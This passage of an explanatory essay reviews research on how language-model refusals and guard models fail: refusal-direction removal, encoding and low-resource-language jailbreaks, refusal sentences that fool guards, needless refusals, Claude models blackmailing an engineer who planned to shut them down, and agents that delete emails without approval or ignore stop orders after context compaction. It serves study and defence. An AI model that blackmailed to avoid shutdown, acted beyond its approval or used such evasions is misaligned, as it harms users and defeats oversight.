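| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 97.5% | 79.6% |

Coalson and Hong report that models trained with their method complied with 88.5 per cent of harmless requests, down from 95.4 per cent without the extra training. That figure is the average of the last two columns, and most of the drop came from harmless requests that sounded harmful. The models refused about one in five of these, up from one in 13, while compliance with ordinary requests hardly fell.

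Fail-closed training blocked slightly more attacks than LAT, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The LAT models refused almost twice as many harmless requests that sounded harmful, so the main advantage of fail-closed training is similar protection with fewer needless refusals.

The training's effect on needless refusals also varies greatly between models. Llama2-7B's compliance with harmful-sounding requests fell from 72 to 46 per cent, while Qwen2.5-14B's rose slightly. In a further test on a newer model, Granite-4.1-8B, compliance rose from 94 to 100 per cent while attack success fell from 46.0 to 1.9 per cent. The compliance test had only 50 prompts, so each accounts for two percentage points. They also came from the same collection as the 200 harmful-sounding prompts used in training, and the models might comply less often with unfamiliar kinds of request.

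Other evidence suggests that useful and needless refusals can be hard to separate. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, then tested the result on requests that only the safety-trained model had refused. In one pair of models, the copied weights transferred 19 of 30 refusals of harmful requests and 11 of 30 refusals of harmless ones. In the other pair, they transferred 21 of 30 refusals of harmful requests and no refusals of harmless ones, but there were only five of the latter to test.

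### Are the new directions independent?

Coalson and Hong looked most closely at Llama3-8B. After fail-closed training, removing all ten directions raised its rate of harmful answers from zero to only 1 per cent. In a comparison version, each round of training removed only the newest direction, so the model could keep using the older ones. This version also learned several directions that could produce refusals, but they did not work as backups for one another. When the researchers removed all ten, it gave harmful answers to 97 per cent of requests.

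Only the first five directions became noticeably active when the fail-closed model processed a harmful prompt. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds trained it to refuse through some mechanism that is not a direction, but they have not identified it.

The five active directions are not fully independent in the nuclear engineering sense, because disguised requests weakened all of them at once, by between 10 and 58 per cent. The model kept refusing because these requests weakened some directions less than others, and enough of the signal remained.

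Llama3-8B still failed under a different disturbance. When Coalson and Hong supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, as in Kaya's forced-start test, it gave harmful answers to more than 80 per cent of requests despite its training. Three of the other models gave harmful answers to 5.5 per cent or less. The backups in Llama3-8B may mainly affect how a reply begins.

Coalson and Hong disabled directions and neurons chosen for their connection with refusal. They did not test random damage, add noise, round the weights or retrain the finished models on harmless text. The closest they came was switching off neurons that mattered for harmful prompts but not for ordinary ones. Three of the four original models reached a harmful-answer rate of at least 85 per cent while losing less than 8 per cent of their accuracy on general tasks. After fail-closed training, no model's harmful-answer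 rate passed 85 per cent until it had lost about 19 per cent of that accuracy. The training is an improvement because it makes refusals harder to remove without also reducing general accuracy.

Removing random directions would be too easy a test. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the refusal direction, so removing it takes away very little of the refusal signal. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), removing up to ten random directions left refusals unchanged in two larger Qwen 3 models but made the smallest model more compliant.

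Rounding and retraining are harder to withstand because they change the weights that produce the directions, and could disturb several directions at once. Zong and colleagues found that refusal is concentrated in the network's middle layers. When they copied weights four layers at a time, copying layers 8 to 11 restored the most refusals in all six comparisons. Fail-closed training makes a model develop different directions but does not make different layers produce them. If all the directions depend on the same few layers, damage to those layers would be a common-cause failure. Researchers could check this fairly easily by rounding or retraining a fail-closed model and sending it the same harmful requests again.

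### Whether refusing is the safe state

Fail-closed training adds backups, so more has to go wrong before the model fails open. Despite its name, it does not make the model fail closed as Westinghouse's brake does. A model that failed closed would refuse every request unless something marked it as acceptable, just as Saltzer and Schroeder's system denies access unless a list of permissions allows it. When impaired, such a model would probably refuse a lot of harmless work.

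An agent's refusal may itself cause harm. If the agent stops halfway through moving a company's files, it may have deleted the old copies without finishing the new ones. Agents' refusals may also be more fragile than refusals in chat. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same prompts to compare refusals in conversation with refusals to act through a tool. As the researchers gradually suppressed the refusal direction, the tool refusals failed first in every model where both kinds failed. An attack success rate of 1.6 per cent in chat may therefore understate the rate for agents.

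*AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a software gate for robots controlled by a language model. The gate checks each action the model proposes and rejects it if the permission has expired, information is missing or the checking program fails. But a gate that rejected everything could leave a robot arm pressing on somebody, so the operator can approve a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or calling for help. These actions have their own narrow rules, so they can remain available when the gate blocks the robot's ordinary work.

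### When the guard model does not answer

A guard model provides redundancy outside the main model, but the surrounding software needs a rule for what to do when the guard is down or too slow.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) presents a filter that keeps programmers from sending confidential data to AI coding assistants. The filter blocks a prompt if its classifier takes longer than ten seconds, the network fails, or the classifier returns anything but a recognised verdict. The designers reason that a false alarm only inconveniences a programmer, while leaked data cannot be recovered. These rules would contain a breakdown like Granite Guardian's, but they do not help when an impaired guard gives a clear but wrong approval.

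In *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), when a timeout occurs, the software blocks high-risk actions but may allow lower-risk ones if it records them and alerts someone. Repeated timeouts switch the whole system to a restricted mode. The designers built a prototype to show that the parts work together, but did not measure how much harm the system prevents.

A company might choose to let requests through when the guard fails because most of them are harmless. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, one in 1,000 is harmful, and the guard fails to respond to one in 1,000. About 1,000 requests then go unchecked. If the software lets them through, roughly one harmful request reaches the model, which may still refuse it, whereas blocking them leaves about 999 harmless requests unanswered.

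This calculation assumes that the guard's failures are unrelated to whether a request is harmful. An attacker who can overload the guard, or write a prompt that takes it too long to process, can make it fail when the harmful request arrives. The calculation also changes when the system can take irreversible actions. Blocking is then usually the better default, provided that stopping is itself safe.

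The system must also be built so that any failure blocks the command. *AuthGuard-R* warns that a robot's controller must not carry out the model's original command if the gate crashes. It recommends placing the gate between the model and the motors so that no command can bypass it.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act mentions redundancy but does not require it. *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may do this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". *Recital 75*, in the Act's preamble, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or goes outside set limits, but the provider still has to work out when an interruption is safe.

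Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product safety laws. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

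The listed uses include employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A system that screens job applicants may be high-risk, but a general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it can answer dangerous questions. The technical standards that would specify the requirements are late. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

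The *10 robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, describes redundancy mainly as a way to keep a service running, with data and model backups and servers in several places. In one example, a system that helps police detect false crime reports runs in several data centres so that a failure at one does not interrupt the service. This redundancy does not help if the model has lost its refusals, because every identical copy has the same fault.

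Two other recommendations in the guide are more useful against impairment. The system should shut itself down if an alert goes unanswered for longer than is safe. Providers should also test a system on hardware that matches what it will run on, including its numerical precision. A provider who did this would test the rounded copy that people use instead of relying on results from the original model.

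## Situations and languages that safety training did not cover

An undamaged language model can still fail to refuse a harmful request. If the request is unlike anything in its safety training, the model may answer it as competently as it answers anything else.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) named this problem mismatched generalization, because a model's abilities carry over to more situations than its tendency to refuse does. They distinguish it from competing objectives, in which a model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse.

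The researchers used 32 harmful requests based on ones that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to test their own models. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to one when asked plainly, and to 11 when the exchange was in a text code that computers use. It had learned to use the code without learning to be as cautious in it as in ordinary text. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, gave only one harmful answer in code, and 29 of its replies were unclear. It could rarely read the code, so it was safe for the same reason as a badly damaged model, which is that it lacked the ability to give a harmful answer.

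Wei and colleagues doubt that making models larger will solve the problem, since each new ability needs its own safety training. They also argue that a safeguard must be about as capable as the model it protects. For example, a filter that cannot read a code cannot flag a harmful message written in it. Their explanation rests on indirect evidence, because the developers had not published what their safety training contained.

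### Speakers of languages with little training text

Attackers choose unusual forms of request on purpose, but many people who write to chatbots in a language that safety training barely covered are just using their own. Researchers call a language low-resource when there is little digital text in it to train on.

Deng and colleagues distinguished these users from attackers in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 undisguised harmful questions in several languages. Both models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

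Yong, Menghini and Bach reported a larger gap in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023). They machine-translated 520 harmful requests into other languages. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1 per cent of the requests in English, but with 79 per cent when a request counted as successful if it worked in any low-resource language. That figure describes an attacker who can try one language after another. For a person who speaks only one of them, the single-language rate is more relevant, and the highest was about 53 per cent. Machine translation can also be clumsy, so a native speaker's wording might have produced a different rate.

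These measurements are of 2023 models and do not establish the failure rates of current ones, though the causes of the gap have probably persisted. In *The Language Barrier* (2024), Shen and colleagues found that models' answers to harmful requests were more often harmful, and more often irrelevant, in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Further safety training helped in high-resource languages but did little in low-resource ones. The researchers concluded that the bottleneck was pre-training, because the training data contained too little text in those languages.

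If so, the risk in a given language may not fall steadily as models improve. A model that barely understands the language cannot give much dangerous help in it, and one that understands it very well can probably recognise a harmful request. A model between these two levels may understand enough to answer but not enough to refuse, as GPT-4 did with the text code. A model could reach this middle level when its developer adds more text in the language to pre-training without changing safety training.

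*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Xinpeng Wang and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain how this happens. Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless prompts into 14 languages and found that removing the refusal direction calculated from English prompts also removed almost all refusals in the other languages. Models therefore seem to use a shared refusal mechanism across languages. Outside English, however, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated, so a harmful request was less likely to trigger that mechanism.

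This is encouraging for developers, who may not need to repeat all their safety training in thousands of languages. If they improve a model's understanding of requests, its existing refusals may start to work. However, the result applies best to languages in which a model already refuses fairly reliably, which are not the ones where the problem is worst. Sharing one direction across languages also allows a common-cause failure, because any damage that removes the direction removes refusals for speakers of every language at once.

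A company could avoid harmful answers by blocking every language it has not tested, but many of the people it turned away would have no good alternative. Someone who asks in Hausa whether a medicine is safe during pregnancy may have nobody else to ask that day, though a confident but nonsensical answer would also serve her badly. The safe state for her might be a short, accurate message in Hausa that directs her to a clinic, and somebody has to write and check that message in advance.

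### Guard models that mistake a refusal for safety

Guard models also have gaps in their training. They learn from examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang et al., 2026) examined two widely used collections of such examples and found that one combination was almost entirely missing.

In the first collection, WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the replies to harmful requests were refusals, and all of these were labelled "harmless". In the other, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled "harmful". This imbalance arises because developers often get harmless replies from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful replies from models without safety training, which do not. But a reply can contain both a refusal and harmful instructions. Training on these examples does little to teach a guard this, because the guard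 can label nearly all of them correctly by treating refusal wording as a sign of safety.

To test whether guards had learned this shortcut, Feng and colleagues inserted one short refusal sentence into each of a set of replies known to be harmful, leaving the harmful content unchanged. They tried three refusal sentences on nine guards from six families, and counted a failure if any of the three changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. The table gives the results for 282 harmful replies with the sentence at the beginning. The percentages are shares of all the harmful replies, including those the guard had missed before the sentence was added.

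| Guard model | Harmful replies caught originally | Lost after a refusal sentence | Lost after the researchers' repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 67% | 38% | 3% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 74% | 22% | 12% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 76% | 16% | 9% |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | 64% | 18% | under 1% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 62% | 6% | under 1% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 77% | 9% | under 1% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 81% | 6% | 0% |
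| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 71% | 6% | not tried |
| Nemotron Content Safety 4B | 65% | 5% | not tried |

WildGuard-7B, trained on WildGuardMix, missed more than half of the harmful replies it had originally caught once refusal sentences were inserted into them. Inserting unrelated or neutral sentences, such as a fact about a capital city, made it miss less than 1 per cent, so the refusal wording was responsible. The two Nemotron guards missed hardly any more replies with refusal sentences than with neutral ones. Their training data included 5,200 additional safe replies that explained a danger, offered other help or changed the subject, so a refusal was no longer the main sign of a safe reply.

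This comparison does not prove that the training data caused the difference, because the guards also differ in other ways. The developers of LlamaGuard3 and Qwen3Guard have not published their data, so outsiders cannot check whether it has the same gap. However, WildGuard's own results support the explanation, since a fragment of a refusal changed its verdict on about 5 per cent of the replies, while the complete sentence changed 21 per cent.

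Five of the guards also report separately whether a reply is a refusal. The harm verdict often changed even when the guard had not mistaken the whole reply for a refusal. In Qwen3Guard-8B, only 19 per cent of the changed harm verdicts came with a changed refusal verdict, and the highest share among the five guards was 66 per cent. An operator who compared the two outputs would therefore miss many of the failures.

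The researchers inserted the sentences deliberately, but a model could produce such a reply on its own. It might open with a stock refusal and then answer anyway, or add a disclaimer at the end. Recovery training could make these replies more common, because a model that recovers halfway through a dangerous answer produces harmful content followed by a refusal. On a second set of harmful replies, adding a refusal sentence at the end caused LlamaGuard3-1B to miss 39 per cent of them and WildGuard-7B to miss 59 per cent. Recovery training and a guard model might then work less well together than either does alone, like a lifejacket worn over an immersion suit. Nobody seems to have tested that combination.

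The repair switches off the small parts of a guard that are most involved in the shortcut, between 0.7 and 8.6 per cent of the components the researchers considered. They found these parts using 300 examples with the refusal sentence at the beginning, but the repair also worked when the sentence came in the middle or at the end, with one slight exception. On average, the seven repaired guards caught 77 per cent of unaltered harmful replies, up from 72 per cent. The repair removed one fault without damaging the rest of the guard, unlike the harmless retraining that left Granite Guardian incoherent. But the researchers could make it only because they already knew which combination was missing.

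### Training on the test and training on reasons

Developers who discover a gap can add examples of it to safety training, but the model may learn to behave well only in those examples. Wei and colleagues saw signs of this in 2023. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request they presented as role play, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to. It also refused a harmless request in the same form. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of their other jailbreak methods worked.

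Anthropic later had a similar problem with agents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude 4 models behaved in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, the model acts as an agent with access to a company's email and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The models sometimes blackmailed him.

The researchers considered three possible explanations for this behaviour: safety training had accidentally rewarded it, it had spread from training in other skills, or safety training had left a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training had consisted of conversations without tools. When the model faced a dilemma while acting as an agent, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pre-training about AIs in such situations, much of it from science fiction.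 In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Further safety training also reduced the bad behaviour, which would be surprising if that training had caused it.

The team then trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often they misbehaved in dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

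| Additional training | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 cases like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar cases, in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same material | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing a dilemma | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, even when the examples closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for the behaviour helped much more. In the advice conversations, the user faced the dilemma and the AI took no action, so they were less like the test, but they worked as well as 28 times as much text about cases like the test. The quality of the answers was essential. An AI had rewritten each one to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why,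 and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

A low score on the dilemmas could still mean that the model had learned only about dilemmas, so the researchers also ran an automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on cases like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer kind of training. The two models differ in other ways, so the audit of the experimental versions is better evidence.

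Kutasov and colleagues call training on the test risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it. A lifejacket maker who adjusted a design until it passed in still water would take the same risk, since the approval test would no longer help detect problems in waves.

Other material that did not resemble the dilemmas also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations produced a small improvement, although the model never needed the tools. The experiments mostly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the company designed both the training and the tests. Its researchers acknowledge that a score of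 zero on these scenarios does not rule out harmful actions in others.

Models can also learn different values from the same examples of good conduct. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on documents describing different sets of principles, then gave both identical training in good behaviour. The models adopted different values, and a developer who looked only at the examples could not have predicted which values each would apply in a new situation.

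### How far the improvements reach

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report broader success in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits lasting several turns and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

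Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) covers ten failures that already had public benchmarks, including three benchmarks for privacy violations. A model that improves on two privacy tests and then does well on the third has generalized somewhat beyond its training, but people had already identified privacy as a problem and worked out how to measure it. The result is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has thought of.

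*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written by another Anthropic team seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, is more pessimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than the result of one experiment, but it comes from people who investigate misbehaviour, including attacks on real computer systems, by newer and more capable models.

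The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training carry over much better than others, and measured the difference in situations they had chosen. Lindsey describes how the training usually turns out. Together, the accounts give developers a good reason to teach principles as well as examples, but they don't justify assuming that a model will behave well in a situation unlike any the developers have tested.

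### Whether a model notices unfamiliar ground

Safety training would need to cover fewer situations if a model could recognise an unfamiliar one and stop. Researchers study this ability in two parts. Out-of-distribution detection means recognising when an input is unlike the training examples. Abstention means declining to answer because the model does not know, or because nobody could know from the information given. Unlike refusal, abstention does not depend on whether the request is harmful.

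A simple detector uses the model's own confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this as a baseline in 2016. A classifier, such as a guard model, calculates a score for each possible verdict and converts the scores into probabilities. With two verdicts, the probability of the first is

*p* = e^*a* ÷ (e^*a* + e^*b*)

where *a* and *b* are the two scores and e is about 2.718. If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73. An operator might decide to trust only verdicts with a probability above 0.9, and send this one to a person.

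This detector can fail because an unfamiliar input can produce a high-confidence result. Suppose an input has the same features as the last one but five times as strongly, far beyond anything in training. In a simple network, the scores could grow in proportion, to 10 and 5, and the probability would rise to 0.993. The detector would stop the first input and pass the second, even though the second is much less familiar. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that a common type of network almost always becomes highly confident far from its training data. The proof does not apply directly to language models, because they rescale their activations at each layer, but it shows that high confidence is not evidence that an input resembles the training data.

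Another approach is to measure familiarity directly, by training a model to estimate how probable an input is. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained several kinds of model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models assigned higher probabilities to the house numbers than to the animals and vehicles.

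A detector also has its own training distribution. WildGuard, which was built to detect harmful replies, failed on a combination missing from its training examples. A detector for unfamiliar requests could fail the same way, and the requests it misses may well be the ones the main model handles worst, especially if both learned from similar data.

When unfamiliar requests are rare, even a fairly good detector can stop more familiar requests than unfamiliar ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 1 per cent of them are unfamiliar. A detector that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly stops 5 per cent of the rest will stop 9,000 unfamiliar requests and 49,500 familiar ones. About five in every six stops would be needless, and an operator would be tempted to make the detector less sensitive.

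Language models can also abstain in words, by saying that they do not know or by asking for more information. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 sets of questions. Some questions have no known answer, some rest on a false assumption and others leave out something essential, as when a parent asks what dose of a medicine to give without stating the child's weight. Larger models were little better at abstaining. Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training concentrates on. Careful instructions from the operator helped, but did not solve the problem.

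These models are now more than a year old. The benchmark also does not measure safety directly, because a model could be bad at admitting that a question has no answer and still good at refusing a harmful one. But the finding about reasoning resembles mismatched generalization. Training that rewards correct answers makes a model more capable but gives it little practice in recognising when it should not answer.

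It may also be getting harder to tell whether a model has noticed something odd. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that searches the written reasoning for signs of doubt could therefore miss doubts that are present in the model's activations. A model that does notice something odd can still draw the wrong conclusion, as agents have done when they discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

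A service can easily recognise some unfamiliar situations without relying on the model. Ordinary software can identify the language of most messages, and a developer knows which languages it has tested refusals in. The service could keep a list of those languages and apply stricter rules to the others, for example by withholding tools that can delete files or send money, while still answering everyday questions. A new language would start under the stricter rules until somebody had tested it, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of relying on permissions. This approach would not help with a situation that nobody had thought to list, such as the first time a chat model received tools.

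## Agents that lose an instruction when their context is summarised

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked an AI agent to go through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that she ran on a Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware, she told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it started clearing the inbox. In screenshots quoted by Futurism's *Safety Last*, the agent wrote that it would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of emails to keep. Yue repeatedly ordered it to stop, using different words each time, but it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes.

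The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction during compaction, when its software replaced a long working record with a shorter summary. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the same workflow had gone well for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger. This was a common-cause failure, because the volume of email that gave the agent so much to delete also filled its record and triggered the compaction.

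The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Yue's orders to stop came after the compaction, so the loss of an earlier instruction does not explain why they had no effect. Her messages may have waited in a queue while the agent carried out a long series of actions, or the agent may have received and ignored them. Killing the processes worked because it did not depend on the agent reading her messages.

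### The context window and compaction

Each time a language model replies or uses a tool, the software around it sends it the whole record of the session so far, because the model does not store the session in its weights. The record includes the developer's standing instructions (the system message), the user's messages, the model's replies and everything the tools have returned. The context window is the longest record the model can take in at once. It holds about 128,000 tokens in many open models and about a million in the newest commercial ones. An agent that reads files or emails can fill it in one session.

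Compaction lets the agent continue past that limit:

1. The software counts the tokens in the record as the agent works.
2. When the count reaches a threshold, often 90 to 95 per cent of the window, the software asks a model to summarise the work so far. This is usually the same model that runs the agent.
3. The software discards the old record and starts a new one with the system message and the summary. Some programs also keep the last few messages.
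4. The agent continues from the summary, and the software repeats the process when the new record fills up.

Suppose the treasurer of a charity asks an agent to read 900 scanned receipts and suggest which duplicates to delete, and adds "do not act until I tell you to". The agent's context window fills up after 600 receipts, and a summary replaces its contents. The summary gives the goal as clearing out duplicate receipts, lists January to August as done with 41 duplicates found, and gives the next steps as checking the remaining months and removing the duplicates. This describes the work accurately, but it changes "suggest" to "remove" and omits the instruction to wait. So when the treasurer types "carry on", the agent deletes the duplicates.

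### Repeating the inbox task

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, set up a similar task to measure how often this happens. They filled an inbox with 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, tools to list, read and delete them. They instructed it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. When the record passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it once, using the same summarising prompt as OpenClaw. A scripted user then sent a short message, such as "Keep going", that did not authorise any deletion. The researchers produced 20 summaries and continued from each of them five times.

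The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction to wait (37 per cent), and in two of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8 per cent).

The sessions share 20 summaries, so they are not fully independent. There was also no comparison agent that kept its full record past 100,000 tokens, so some of the increase may have come from the agent reaching the stage of the job where deleting is the obvious next step.

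When the scripted user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction was therefore a large part of the problem, but the agent also disobeyed an instruction it had just received. In one session it wrote its own approval and then deleted an email. In another it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and went on to delete eight emails.

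### Deleted rules and fading attention

A rule can also lose influence while it is still in the context, because models often make less use of text from much earlier. A chatbot's safeguards may weaken over a long conversation even when nothing has been summarised. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tried to separate this effect from cases where the summary left the rule out.

In each of Chen's test sessions, the agent received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then several ordinary tasks, and finally a request that would break the rule. A program checked the agent's final action, for example by reading the recipient's address. The main experiment covered nine rules, seven models and 1,323 sessions. No model broke a rule when it had the full record, but after one compaction, models broke the rule in 30 per cent of sessions. When nobody had stated a rule, they took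 the action that the rule would have prohibited in 47 per cent of sessions. For five of the models, a separate model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. The agent never broke the rule in the 90 sessions where the summary contained it, but did in 38 per cent of the 315 where it was missing.

Chen then edited the summaries by hand for one model, GLM-5.1. The model never broke the rule when it was visible in an uncompacted record of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60 per cent of the time when the summary omitted it, and the violations stopped when Chen put the sentence back into the same summary. Deleting the rule is therefore enough on its own to cause the failure.

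But 5,900 tokens is a short record for an agent. Wang and colleagues measured both effects at about 100,000 tokens, using six rules and letting gpt-oss-120b reply or use tools freely:

| What the model received | Replies that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Full record without the rule | 27.8% |
| Full record with the rule near the start | 73.4% |
| Summary of the record with the rule | 31.8% |
| Summary with the rule added at the end | 99.7% |

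The model followed the rule about 26 points less often in the full record than when the rule came right at the end of a short summary. Compaction lowered compliance by another 42 points. In long sessions, deleting the rule seems to reduce compliance more than letting its influence fade, but an operator who switched compaction off would still see the model follow the rule less often.

The model that writes the summaries may matter more than the one that acts on them. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 per cent of sessions when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 per cent when it worked from DeepSeek's. Each group had only 15 sessions, but the difference is large. An operator who has a cheaper model write the summaries could weaken a safeguard without changing the agent.

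Compaction also affects different safeguards than rounding and retraining do. Chen's test included four prohibitions that models tend to observe without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's personal data. Violations of these rose by only 6 points on average after compaction, compared with 50 points for the five company rules. A summary can drop a company rule because the rule exists only in the record, but it does not alter the weights, where safety training stores refusals.

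### Which instructions disappear

Wang and colleagues also collected 126 instructions that people had written in software bug reports, along with the records of the agents that fixed the bugs. One instruction was to ignore certain error messages. None of the six compaction methods kept more than 28.6 per cent of the instructions.

The consequences were milder than that suggests. The researchers gave a model each compacted record and asked it to choose between an action that followed the missing instruction and one that broke it. It chose correctly 80 to 86 per cent of the time, compared with 93 to 98 per cent when they restored the instruction. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Many of the instructions probably either asked for something a sensible programmer would do anyway or could be inferred from the rest of the summary.

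Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found a lower rate of loss in 44 real sessions between programmers and a coding agent. They used a language model to extract 269 instructions that still applied when compaction took place, and to check each one against the summary. The summaries kept 81 per cent of them, but the losses were uneven:

| Kind of instruction | Dropped from the summary |
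|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to go about the work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |
| All instructions | 19% |

Instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, were about six times as likely to disappear as descriptions of the product. A second, stricter judging model put the overall loss at 24.5 per cent and found a similar pattern. Yue's instruction to wait for approval is the kind that summaries drop most often.

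The two studies' results differ so much partly because they used different instructions. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 rules of their own, such as giving measurements in metric units, into long records about other things, and the summaries kept only 17 per cent of them on average. Such records give a summarising model little indication that these rules matter to the job. Retention also depends heavily on the model and prompt. GPT-5.4-mini kept anything from 7 to 98 per cent of the same rules, depending on the prompt and the kind of record, so there is no general rate of loss.

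Repeated compaction makes the losses worse. Salle and colleagues asked agents to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary in a session omitted 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.9 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. The agent writes each new summary from a record that begins with the previous one, so it can rarely recover a rule that an earlier summary omitted. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7, although both were explicitly instructed to include constraints that should persist.

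Agents that lose a rule do not necessarily break it. In the same programming task, agents broke a rule in 23 of the 3,940 cases where a summary had dropped it (0.6 per cent) and in three of the 1,040 where a summary had kept it (0.3 per cent). In the real sessions, the figures were seven of 24 and 26 of 137. Agents broke dropped rules more often in both settings, but either difference could easily be due to chance. In ten of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs where the agent broke a rule, it did so before any compaction, so forgetting cannot be the reason in those ten.

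This is the best evidence against treating compaction as a major hazard in ordinary work. Chen's 30 per cent comes from sessions in which the next request was designed to break the missing rule. In the real sessions, half of the dropped instructions never became relevant again. The risk depends on how likely the forbidden action is to come up and whether anyone can undo it. In a job such as clearing an inbox, the forbidden action is likely to come up and hard to undo.

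### Why ordinary benchmarks miss the loss

Salle and colleagues ran agents on three demanding benchmarks that involved reproducing research papers, rebuilding software and training small models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with earlier compaction on one benchmark and possibly on a second.

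The benchmarks have a fixed goal, no user who adds instructions along the way, and a disk where the agent saves its work. If a summary leaves out how a piece of code works, the agent can reread the file, but it can't recover a prohibition this way because nobody wrote it into a file. The score also measures the finished product, so an agent that copied forbidden code may do as well as one that didn't.

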